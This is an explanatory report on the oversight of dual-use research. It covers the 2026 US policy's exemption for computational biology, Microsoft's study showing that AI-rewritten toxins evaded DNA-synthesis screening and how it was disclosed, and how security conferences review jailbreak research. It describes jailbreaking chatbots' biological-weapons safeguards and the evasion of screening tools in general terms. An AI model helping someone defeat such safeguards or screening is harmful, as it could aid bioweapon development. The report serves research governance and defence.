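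The lack of an announcement does not prove that the government missed the first two dates. It may have appointed the review body without publicity, and another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue their implementation guidance. But the officials who announced the policy seem to have meant the shorter period. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance within 120 days, and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) told the university's scientists to expect it by 17 November.

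Any delay affects laboratory scientists much more than it affects researchers who only design organisms on a computer. The suspension under the executive order continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. In September, NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* confirmed that projects already identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remained paused.

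### The computational clause

The U.S. Government policy addresses computational work in two sentences. The policy applies if a team proposes to make or alter an agent on the basis of in silico research and the project would meet one of the definitions. "Purely computational" research, however, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Such research expressly includes developing models and software and using them to design novel forms of biological agents.

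The policy therefore covers planning to make an agent but not designing one. A federally funded team can use an AI system to design a more transmissible virus, save the sequence and write a paper about it without falling under the policy. If the team then proposes to build the virus, the policy applies before laboratory work begins.

The exception for entities of concern covers research conducted in a country of concern, or conducted elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The same harmless software project could qualify for federal money with a partner in Canada but lose it with a partner in a listed country. The exception makes sense as a rule about foreign access to research, but it has little to do with the biological risk of the design.

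Research that is "not prohibited" is not necessarily exempt from review. Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is not prohibited either, but it must go through two levels of review. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, and institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research against the definitions. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln accordingly tells its researchers that the policy applies to in silico work as well as to experiments on living things. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) repeats the clause but does not settle whether it exempts computational research from review.

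On the most natural reading of the policy, a computational biologist seeking federal money must still sign the attestation but can usually answer no. Both definitions require research "with a biological agent", and the policy defines an agent as a microorganism, a toxin, infectious material or a component of one. A sequence stored in a file only describes such an agent. The agencies could settle the question with a paragraph in their guidance.

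The word "purely" may cause more trouble in practice. At the National Academies workshop, Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that most of the lab's projects combine computation with experiments. If a proposal for a design tool includes a few laboratory tests of the tool's output, it is no longer purely computational. It would then need review only if those tests might create an agent that meets the definitions.

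### Information hazards and the AI monitoring group

The policy defines "significant negative societal consequences" to include an information hazard, and researchers must also consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they classify their work. A biology reviewer can therefore object that an experiment would show other people how to cause harm, which is almost the reverse of the Common Rule's restriction on IRBs.

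But an information hazard satisfies only one of the two conditions. The project must also involve a biological agent and risk one of the seven outcomes. If a chatbot gives a researcher accurate instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, the text may be a serious information hazard, but the researcher has not worked with an agent. The policy therefore mostly excludes dangerous information from a language model, though it covers the same information from a laboratory.

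Under the policy, OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. The policy gives the group no deadline and no power to examine or stop individual projects, so Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* seems too generous in describing it as a new oversight body that will review the technology's use. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years in light of new technology, and the group's findings could presumably prompt a change sooner.

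### Is the boundary in the right place?

At a National Academies workshop in 2025, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology gave a strong argument for not regulating computational design. She said AI design tools are "really just generating hypotheses that are on a computer", and that people need to worry about the designs as biological agents only once someone has made them. Researchers must filter the designs and test them in the laboratory, and many will fail. The same tools also help to design vaccines and antibodies, so a rule that slowed them could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

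Gronvall also warned, citing the bird flu controversy, that some of the ignorance about H5N1, the strain then circulating in birds and cows, came from how difficult it had become to study. The benefits of restricting research are usually invisible, because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen, but the harms are also hard to see.

Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory was more worried. She argued that powerful biological threats might now come from code, and that the tools for simulating biology were developing faster than the norms for sharing them. Most journals require authors to release their models or code with their results. A design can therefore become public before any laboratory asks permission to build it, and whoever builds it may not be applying for a federal grant.

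Both sides have a point, and the weight each deserves depends on how often the designs work. As the success rate rises, a design becomes more like a set of instructions than a hypothesis. Stuart's assessment was explicitly about the tools of the time. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still thought AI-generated designs might not be viable, but noted that the only way to find out is to synthesise and test them.

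Other federal policies also apply their checks to laboratory research and orders for biological materials. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed a broader biosafety policy for the institutions it supports, but it would cover research "in laboratory settings". On 5 November the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules, which will require recipients of federal life sciences money to buy from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the duties fall on suppliers and customers and not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

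Screening makes the boundary easier to defend, because somebody at least inspects a design before it is physically made. However, NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect some new AI-designed sequences. Testing this requires adversarial research, much of it computational.

### Three studies under the policy

The invented team from the beginning of this reference jailbreaks commercial chatbots with questions about biological weapons. Its members are computer scientists without life sciences funding who study how language models refuse requests, so they would have a strong case that this is not life sciences research. Even if a federal biology grant paid for the study, the work would be purely computational, and the team could truthfully attest that it created no agent. No committee would have to review the questions, the saved answers or the plan to publish the code.

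The study would lose its eligibility for funding if the federal grant also paid for a partner in a country of concern to do part of the work, even if the answers turned out to be harmless. This assumes that the study counted as life sciences research.

People outside universities are being encouraged to do similar work. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI runs a competition that offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Not everyone who gets around such safeguards means harm. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people it described as working scientists had circumvented the protections on its models. It did not allege that they intended harm.

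In a second study, a team tests the safeguards a developer has added to stop a biological design model from designing anything dangerous. Such a model is an AI system trained on biological data that proposes new proteins or genetic sequences. This study is much closer to biology, and if a federal agency pays for it, the lead researcher will probably have to sign an attestation.

The answer would still be no, because the clause expressly allows people to design novel agents, even if the safeguards fail and the team may end up with a folder of potentially dangerous designs. An auditor who happened to select the attestation would find it correct. A cautious university could send the project to its review committee anyway, and it would have the best reason to do so in this case. The committee would need outside help, though, since the policy requires its members to understand the life sciences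 and does not mention AI. Microsoft's test of DNA-synthesis screening was a study of this general kind, and the company's researchers had to arrange much of the review themselves.

Finally, the design team might ask a federal agency to fund making some of its designs to test whether they work. If a design could plausibly produce one of the seven outcomes with serious consequences, the researcher needs the institutional committee's analysis and the proposal must go to the national review body. If the purpose is to make an agent with such properties, the agency must refuse to fund it. The team could avoid much of this oversight by testing harmless proteins as stand-ins, which would often be the better experiment.

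The threshold for "potential" research is hard to apply when a project produces many designs. If 1 design in 1,000 is likely to work, a researcher could reasonably say that a single design falls outside the definition because its success is technically possible but highly unlikely. But a team that makes 1,000 designs has a good chance of at least one success, so the committee would have to judge the project as a whole.

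A wet-lab test is also the surest way to learn whether the earlier studies produced anything dangerous. The policy's strictest controls apply to such tests, which is sensible because a test might itself create the danger. But as a result, a team can publish a model's answers or designs without review when nobody knows whether they work.

### A proposal to extend dual-use review to language models

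In 2023 Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed applying the concept of dual-use research of concern to generative AI, in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They thought the criteria developed for the life sciences could be redefined for language models, and they recommended ways to use them in research. They acknowledged that the approach had shown both advantages and drawbacks in biology. They saw part of its value as political, because it could make society more aware of what generative AI might do.

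The 2026 list, though it came later, suggests how biological categories of risk might translate to AI research. A vaccine that stops working is a little like a safeguard that a jailbreak defeats. An agent that resists treatment resembles a model that keeps a dangerous behaviour after safety training, and an agent that can infect a wider range of hosts resembles an attack that works on many companies' models. Recreating an extinct virus has no obvious equivalent.

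The translated criteria would cover too much adversarial research. Few biologists try to make a pathogen resist treatment, but adversarial researchers routinely try to defeat defences. Nearly every jailbreak paper would meet at least one criterion, including those that find a minor flaw in an old model. Reviewers would have to sort the papers by how serious the consequences could be, which is what people agree on least. Gronvall told the National Academies workshop that a general threshold was hard to set even for computational biology, because nobody can reliably predict how a malicious person would apply the research.

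A 90-day review is tolerable for a laboratory project that will take years. If a jailbreak study had to wait as long, the jailbreak might stop working before the reviewers finished, and developers would learn of it late. Funding conditions would also reach fewer researchers than in the life sciences, since a jailbreak study often needs no grant.

In one respect, however, the case for review is stronger in AI than in biology. The argument for leaving biological designs unreviewed is that someone still has to make the organism, which takes skill, equipment and materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. But anyone who copies a working jailbreak or a piece of malicious code has the finished product. The reasoning behind the computational clause therefore gives little support to leaving software attacks unreviewed, although it does support not reviewing a chatbot's untested advice about pathogens.

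A narrower rule would avoid most of the objections. Stuart suggested basing publication decisions on a design's intended function and how easily and accurately someone could make it. A workshop participant gave the example of expert review before publication if a model enables the design of a new pathogen with high fidelity. The equivalent for attack research might be review only when an attack reliably gets a current model to give dangerous help that is hard to find elsewhere. This would exempt the great majority of jailbreak papers, but someone would first have to measure how much help the model gives, and for biology that again requires people who understand the subject.

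Some institutions have acted ahead of the US federal government. Germany's committees for security-relevant research use a definition that extends beyond the life sciences. Lawrence Livermore has begun to extend its dual-use reviews to computational research, according to Brase, who told the National Academies workshop that "we definitely do not have the tools that we need" for it.

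## Microsoft's test of DNA-synthesis screening and review by the researchers themselves

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI could rewrite toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders failed to detect them. The study had no human subjects for an IRB to protect, and because it was done entirely on a computer, even the US policy of 2026 would not have prohibited it. The researchers therefore arranged most of the review themselves. They told the suppliers and the US government, waited about 14 months before telling the public, and funded a non-profit to guard their most sensitive data. As far as their accounts show, the only outside demand came from the journal *Science*, which wanted them to reveal more.

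### What the tests found

The argument for leaving computational biology unregulated relies on the fact that someone still has to physically make the design, which usually means ordering DNA from a specialist company. The argument is much weaker if the company's sequence screening doesn't work.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer, whether freely available AI tools could change a toxin's sequence while preserving its function. The team later called this the Paraphrase Project. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recounts that they began with thousands of versions of the poison ricin and asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), to screen them. The screening flagged almost none. Jacob Beal, whose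 team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, saw the same result with his own product. He told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that the altered toxins went through "like a hot knife through butter" (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025).

The team then widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses, and tried four screening tools. The original tools' performance varied widely, and some caught hardly any of the most worrying designs. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that, after the makers patched the tools, they caught an average of 97% of the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to work.

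Nobody made the proteins, so it is not known how many would have been poisonous. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) take its results as evidence that today's design tools may not be able to produce a protein that both works and evades the patched software. They expect the software to become less effective as the design tools improve.

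### Whom the team told, and when

Horvitz and Wittmann directly contacted the leaders of Twist and IDT, including their chief executives. They also shared a draft privately with a few people they trusted, some of them in government. One was Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, who brought the paper to the workshop. Horvitz recalled to The Tech that McKelvey told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

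A biosecurity lead at the White House science office, OSTP, called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix. Horvitz consulted Charlie Bell, the head of Microsoft's security division, on how to handle such flaws, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He then set up the equivalent of a computer emergency response team, a group of specialists who work on a flaw in confidence until they have a fix. The group drew on DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity experts.

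The group had to decide whom else it could safely tell. It reasoned that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. This rule was practical, since secrecy would not have stopped such people anyway, but it meant that most of the people included were insiders.

According to Wittmann, the first fix reached all the major screening platforms within a week or two. Checking that the fixes worked for other proteins took longer, and the confidential phase lasted ten months. In about July 2024 the team informed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries, and told its members where to get the updated software. The team posted a preprint outlining the flaw in December 2024, and *Science* published the full paper in October 2025.

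For comparison, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considered 45 to 90 days' notice appropriate for an ordinary software flaw. One reason to take longer here is that the same weakness tends to appear in several screening tools at once, as Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*. A chatbot jailbreak that works on several companies' models poses a similar problem. But the delay also had a drawback, because a supplier outside the consortium that used less common software may not have known it had a problem until the preprint made the weakness public.

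Fixing the software took less time than deciding what to publish and how, which Wittmann estimates took the team one and a half to two years.

### What *Science* asked for

The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about the paper and received conflicting advice. Some advisers wanted full openness so that others could check the work and build on it, while others thought that no one should share this kind of information. The team compromised by leaving out some sensitive details.

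*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. Horvitz was not surprised, since he wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. But the journal's objection was reasonable, because readers who can't repeat a test of security software have to trust the researchers' claim that the software now works.

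The team resolved the problem through managed access. It would deposit the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which would release it to people with a good reason to see it. *Science* agreed. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes this as the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. Peer review made the research more open than its authors had first intended. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, notes that the published version contains a lot of information that the preprint left out.

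### How managed access works

Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Alexanian says in the podcast that most applicants should succeed if they have a reason to use the data and either belong to a recognisable institution or can explain why they don't. The team based the process on DNA suppliers' customer checks. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons so that they can reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

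The material falls into three tiers, which the team ranked by how much work each would save somebody who wanted to do harm:

- the rewritten protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the code that produced them

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material to everyone once the risk has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely, modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. This is a real improvement on simply offering data "on request", because authors who do that rarely plan for when they stop responding to requests.

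However, IBBIS, which controls access to the data, is not fully independent. It employs one of the paper's authors, and Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, pays for the programme. An outside scientist who suspects the patches are weaker than the paper reports therefore needs data from an organisation with some stake in the answer. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has abused this position, but there seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied for access or been turned down. The team used the same arrangement for its follow-up paper in July 2026.

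### Which steps were compulsory

The team's published accounts mention very few outside requirements.

| Step | Who decided | Outside requirement mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Running the first test | Horvitz and Wittmann | None |
| Telling suppliers and officials | The Microsoft researchers | None |
| Keeping the flaw confidential | The team, after an official's advice | None |
| Patching the software | The software's makers | None |
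| Adding detail to the paper | The team | *Science*'s reviewers asked for it |
| Managed access | The team proposed it | *Science* had to accept it |
| Endowing the programme | Microsoft | None |

The first row of the table is the most worrying. No outsider seems to have reviewed the plan before the researchers had thousands of redesigned toxins on a computer. That was probably tolerable in this case, because turning a file of sequences into a poison still takes several difficult steps. Starting without outside review would be much riskier with malicious software.

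McKelvey's advice is also hard to classify. A researcher might hesitate to ignore a White House official, particularly one who could be useful later, but nothing in the accounts suggests that McKelvey could have forbidden the team to publish. Microsoft chose to wait, and a less patient company could have announced its findings right away.

### Objections to restricting the data

At the National Academies workshop on computational biology, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued for "open science by default" in biological AI generally. He accepted that some material needs controlled access, but thought that such control has limits and that researchers should consider the risks much earlier, when they can still decide not to do the work. The Microsoft team also heard from people who believed that nobody could build defences without the information.

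Alexanian replies that the team restricted as little as it could. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would make harm any easier than it already was for someone with the same open tools. She says this comparison let them publish more. She also reports that scientists found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, many of which contained little data.

The comparison is sensible, but it depends on guesses. James Diggans of Twist, another author, told the workshop that reviewers' opinions had varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have too much influence, because authors keep removing material until every reviewer is satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins and testing whether they worked as weapons. Diggans wanted formal norms for deciding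 what counts as a significant information hazard.

Access controls can also be unfair, because a rule that favours well-known institutions may be harder for capable researchers elsewhere to satisfy. Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors who handled the paper, suggested at the workshop that people who design such controls should ask less well-resourced scientists for their views.

On balance, the restriction seems justified in this case, because anyone can read the findings and, if IBBIS is as welcoming as Alexanian intends, a serious critic can get the withheld material. That conclusion would change if legitimate applicants reported long waits or unexplained refusals.

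### Internal review at companies

Microsoft has been unusually open about whom its researchers consulted. It has named the security executive who advised them and described the discussions with agencies and experts. Its accounts don't mention an internal ethics committee that had to approve the study or could have stopped it. The company may have had one, but the accounts don't show whether anyone at Microsoft could have refused its chief scientific officer.

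EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds AI models of proteins, has described a more formal procedure. The company's Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that staff first test a new model on a fixed set of tasks related to risk. Outside experts then judge whether the model makes harm more likely or easier, and whether the benefits of releasing it outweigh the risks. The company can respond by limiting access, releasing the model in stages or removing data. For its ESM-3 model, it left out millions of viral sequences, which made the model worse at some tasks that vaccine researchers care about.

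Sofroniew said his reviewers had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That instruction avoids endless speculation, but it also lets the company influence the reviewers' conclusions by choosing which risks they consider. The workshop's record does not show whether the experts could have blocked a release or whether the company publishes their opinions.

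The procedure also covers product releases, which are a different matter from attack research. A company could review every model carefully before launch and still let its security staff attack one without anyone's approval. OpenAI's safety committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face breach, but that was after the damage. To judge a company's oversight of attack research, an outsider would need to know who approves experiments before they start, whether those people are independent of the team, and how often they refuse.

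### Could other researchers do the same?

The Microsoft team had experts in the relevant fields, found the problem before any known attacker did and got it fixed. Probably no existing committee would have done better. Diggans told Horvitz that he was glad Microsoft had found the problem first.

But the team had advantages that most researchers lack. Horvitz could get the attention of a supplier's chief executive, and he already had contacts at OSTP. A doctoral student with the same discovery might have spent weeks looking for someone to take it seriously. The suppliers also cooperated willingly, even though the team was telling them that their safeguards didn't work.

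Money is another obstacle. At the workshop, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, warned that managed access is expensive and that independent academics and small start-ups can't afford it, and she wanted governments to help pay. For now, much of the work relies on philanthropy. For instance, the funder Sentinel Bio supported *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which covers access to the design tools themselves.

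The fix may not last, either. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that DNA screening can remain the main safeguard. "We're going to have to retreat from this supposed choke point," he said in HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins*. Adam Clore of IDT, who co-wrote the paper, partly agrees and compares the situation to an arms race. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, but a single well-connected team can't be expected to volunteer for that indefinitely.

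Some of the arrangements are becoming permanent. Alexanian and colleagues report that a consortium of biosecurity organisations now has data-sharing agreements for handling such flaws and is setting up a standing working group. Its members have already had to respond to another research team's study. This should help the next doctoral student know whom to contact, but it won't help with suppliers that don't screen their orders. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, from life scientists and people who build AI and biotechnology, asks legislators to make screening compulsory.

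The approach is harder to apply to attacks on language models. The invented university team could sort its code and the chatbots' saved answers into tiers, but it would need an organisation willing to vet applicants and someone to pay for the vetting. It would also struggle to warn everyone in confidence. A few companies make most DNA-screening software, but anyone may be running a copy of an open-weight model, and the team has no way to find all the users.

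## USENIX Security and the ethics committees of security conferences

*Science* got Microsoft's researchers to reveal more because they wanted to publish there. Security researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the leading ones have used the same leverage to set up their own ethics reviews. Their reviewers can consider how other people might use a paper's results, which an IRB is not allowed to do. But they see the work only after the experiments are over, and they seldom study its ethics closely unless one of them raises a concern. USENIX Security went furthest when it began requiring every paper to discuss ethics in 2025, but it has dropped that rule for 2027.

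The four leading computer security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

### The Menlo Report

The conferences take much of their ethical vocabulary from the 2012 Menlo Report. The report grew out of a 2009 argument about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Researchers disagreed about whether they could infiltrate a botnet to study it, according to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026).

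The Menlo Report adapts the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics from the 1970s that followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Its companion volume explains why computing needed its own version: experiments on computer systems run faster and on a much larger scale than medical ones, and they can harm people who are not their subjects. The report has four principles:

- respect for persons, which includes obtaining informed consent and protecting vulnerable people
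- beneficence, which includes keeping data confidential and weighing a study's risks against its benefits
- justice, which includes sharing the burdens of research fairly
- respect for law and public interest, which includes complying with data protection law

For the hypothetical team that jailbreaks commercial chatbots, beneficence matters most, because the risks the team must weigh include misuse of the code by strangers who download it. Respect for persons applies to the services' other customers, who never agreed to share a system with an experiment. Justice concerns who would suffer if criminals used the attack, possibly people whose chatbot provider is slow to fix it.

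In 2022, ten years after the report appeared, IEEE S&P became the first of the four conferences to mention it in a call for papers. By 2025, NDSS and USENIX Security referred to it too. Some of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed found it hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its day. It is still the closest thing the field has to a common standard, even though its US sponsor has archived it.

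### Encore and the attached statement

SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, had ethical concerns about Encore, a 2015 study of web censorship by Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster. Instead of rejecting the paper, it published it with a statement about its ethics on the first page. When people visited an ordinary website that was taking part, Encore made their browsers request material from other sites in the background to find out which ones were blocked. A visitor in a country with a repressive government might therefore appear to have looked for forbidden material. In 2021, NDSS also put an ethics statement on the first page of a paper, which was about tracking people through their web browsers.

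Security researchers still disagree about such statements. One senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that they were meant to make the committee's decision transparent, and a former programme chair saw the statement as a warning to others. Critics think that publishing the paper sets a bad example even with a statement on the first page. They also point out that authors often post a copy on a preprint server without the statement, so many readers never see it.

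### From one sentence to a standing committee

In the 2000s, a security conference's whole programme committee could meet in one room and discuss every paper, and the chairs could watch for ethical problems themselves. USENIX Security's call for papers first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. The other three top security conferences followed over the next four years.

Informal oversight became harder as the conferences grew. NDSS received 694 submissions for 2024 and 1,311 for 2025, when its 167 committee members wrote an average of more than 20 reviews each. The dispute over the Linux kernel study gave the conferences another reason to act. Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned it as a cause of the changes, though one senior researcher considered it only a catalyst. USENIX Security's first research ethics committee (REC), in 2022, consisted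 of 15 experienced reviewers whom the chairs asked to look at papers that others had flagged.

| Conference | Ethics first in the call for papers | Who examines flagged papers | Ethics section |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | REC since 2022 | Compulsory in 2025 and 2026, recommended for 2027 |
| NDSS | 2015 | REC since 2024 or 2025 | Not compulsory for every paper |
| IEEE S&P | 2017 | REC since 2022 | Not compulsory for every paper |
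| CCS | 2017 | Track chairs | Compulsory in 2026 if the paper raises ethical concerns |

Sources differ on when the committees began. Hantke and colleagues put the start of IEEE S&P's committee in 2022, while Sri Ramulu and colleagues give 2022 in one footnote and 2023 in another. The earlier year is almost certainly right, since the conference announced the committee in 2021 for its next edition. For NDSS, Hantke and colleagues give 2025, but Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that the 2024 call for papers already described the committee's role.

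In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four to make every author write about ethics. USENIX, the association that runs the conference, reasoned that reviewers needed this text because they would be evaluating the ethics of all submissions. For 2026 it also prescribed a method. Authors had to list everyone their research might affect, including companies, society and the research team, and describe the effects of both the experiments and the publication. They also had to explain how they had reduced the harms, which harms remained, and why they had decided to go ahead. They could use another method if they justified it.

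USENIX expected authors to consider in their stakeholder analysis how publication might affect people "now and in the future". A team could therefore get a quick exemption from its university and still have to justify its work to the conference.

Davis and colleagues cite the 2026 rule as part of a wider trend, and the larger conferences' policies influence others. In 2026, ACM CCS told its authors to follow the USENIX policy for detailed guidance. Financial Cryptography and Data Security, a smaller conference, takes the 2027 rules in its *Ethics and Etiquette* policy from IEEE S&P.

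### What USENIX asks of papers that attack AI

USENIX Security accepts papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its 2026 guidelines require any paper on the security of machine learning to include a threat model, which describes the imagined attacker, the parts of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is. The requirement exists for scientific reasons, but the threat model also helps anyone judging the ethics, because a practical attack that works on many companies' models is more dangerous than one that works only in a laboratory.

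Researchers who find a vulnerability should tell whoever can fix it as soon as they discover it. If they have not done so before submitting, they need a convincing argument that the delay was better for the public, or the conference may reject the paper. They must also name the organisations they told and describe the outcome. When a flaw affects many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cyber security agency.

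The guidelines on live systems explicitly cover APIs, which let programs use a company's private model. Before attacking a model through an API, researchers should work out what the experiment could cost the company and whether it could disturb other users. They should run fewer tests if they can, and consider other methods even if these are harder. They can't justify an experiment just by pointing out that earlier papers did the same thing. This is a demanding rule for jailbreak research, where automated attacks on commercial models are routine.

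USENIX has become more lenient about research that breaks a company's terms of service. In its 2025 guidelines, it asked authors who had broken such terms to justify this in the paper. A year later, it still expected them to have considered the risks, but accepted that they might prefer to leave out some or all of the details. Researchers can therefore avoid publishing what could amount to a confession, but reviewers have less to check.

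The research team's welfare also counts. Authors should explain how they protected colleagues from disturbing material and show that the most junior members could make decisions that were right for them. In the invented study, the graduate students who read the chatbots' saved answers would need a real chance to refuse the task.

Another policy at the same conference encourages attack researchers to share their work openly. In 2026 authors had to make their code and data available to reviewers when they submitted a paper, and the conference would then accept it only on condition that the material remained public. Researchers could withhold an attack that criminals might use before defences were in place, but they had to explain why. Publishing attack code is therefore the default, and authors must ask for an exception. This suits most security research, since reviewers can hardly assess a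 tool they can't run. For a jailbreak that works on current models, it would be safer to let reviewers see the code in confidence, which USENIX recommends for 2027 when authors cannot release their material publicly.

Under both sets of guidelines, the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. USENIX also considers it unethical for researchers to foresee a harm and run the experiment anyway, even if they then write up advice on how others might avoid it.

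### How a committee handles a flagged paper

Suppose the invented jailbreak study is submitted to a conference with an REC. Three reviewers assess its method and results. One notices that the questions concerned biological weapons and that the code is already online, so she raises an ethics flag on her review form and explains her concern.

One or two members of the REC then read the paper and question the authors through the conference's submission software. They might ask which companies the team warned, how many attacks it sent to live services, and whether anyone checked the saved answers for dangerous content. They may ask further questions after the authors reply.

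The exchange often settles the matter. If the team warned the companies but forgot to say so, adding a paragraph to the final version is enough. If the team hasn't warned them, it still can. But if the experiment overloaded a service that a hospital was using, revising the paper won't undo that. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that authors can often fix missing disclosures but can't fix the mistreatment of participants.

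The REC makes a recommendation but has no formal power to reject a paper. The programme chairs decide whether to accept the paper, ask for changes, attach a statement or reject it. Most interviewees thought that a conference should reject unethical work even if the results are important. One junior researcher disagreed, arguing that rejecting a paper about an attack leaves its authors to find a defence on their own. This worry is reasonable for attack research, but coordinated disclosure would address much of it by involving the people who can fix the flaw.

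CCS divides papers into tracks by subject and leaves ethical problems to the chairs of each track rather than a central committee. A track chair who works on machine learning is more likely to understand a jailbreak than an REC member who specialises in hardware. But chairs of different tracks may decide similar problems differently, and no group sees all the difficult cases.

The committees have tried to widen their expertise. USENIX Security added philosophers to its REC in 2025 and paired each with a technical member. Two interviewees mentioned the experiment, which reportedly worked well.

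### Ethics in the papers of 2024

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined 1,154 papers from the four conferences in 2024, before any of the conferences required an ethics section. They found that 839 papers, nearly three-quarters, did not discuss ethics. Of the other 315, 270 had a section devoted to it.

Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with only about a fifth of the other 1,038. Many of the 839 papers that did not discuss ethics contained mathematical proofs or new system designs and may have had little to discuss, so the omission was not necessarily a failing.

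The researchers also found at least one principle of the Menlo Report in 251 papers, although only 36 named the report. The most common theme was risk and benefit, which appeared in 159 papers. But a mention could be just a statement that the work did no harm, and the researchers could rarely follow the authors' reasoning from the published text.

The count depended partly on the coders' judgement. Three people coded the first 30 papers together, then two worked independently until they had covered 460. After that, one person coded each paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total. They may have missed ethics discussions that used unusual wording. The count also leaves out studies that conferences rejected and ideas that researchers gave up for ethical reasons. Hantke and colleagues searched the same year's papers automatically for terms such as "ethical considerations"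 and found them in 22.3%, reasonably close to the 27% that the manual reading implies.

Interviews by Sri Ramulu and colleagues with 24 security researchers suggest that many think harder about ethics than their papers show. Several had abandoned projects because they could find no acceptable way to do them. Many relied on instinct or on what a supervisor had taught them, and most had no formal training. One reviewer doubted that peer review could establish whether a study had been ethical, since reviewers can judge only how the authors describe it.

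The interviewers recruited through their own professional network, and everyone had agreed to talk about ethics, so the sample probably leans towards people who care about it. Reviewers' assumptions also caused problems. One researcher complained that an American reviewer had objected to a study because the reviewer assumed that students shared rooms, which they did not at that university.

### The dispute over compulsory sections

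Many authors missed the change when USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of the papers in its first submission cycle for 2025, mainly because they had no ethics section. The chairs counted 350 administrative rejections for breaches of any submission rule among that year's 2,385 submissions, with 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The drop suggests that authors had become more familiar with the rules.

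These papers failed on a formality, and the chairs could have rejected an entirely harmless paper for the same reason. In 2026 a paper could still be rejected for a wrongly named appendix. "Almost anyone I've talked to hates it," one programme chair told Hantke and colleagues about the requirement.

That team studied how the conferences' policies had developed and what researchers thought of them. It analysed 99 calls for papers from 1998 to 2025, along with 12 messages from chairs and 37 review forms. Between April 2025 and January 2026 the lead author also interviewed ten senior researchers, most of them former chairs, and ten junior ones. Eleven of the 20 worked in the United States. The interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is, and people who dislike the subject may have declined to take part.

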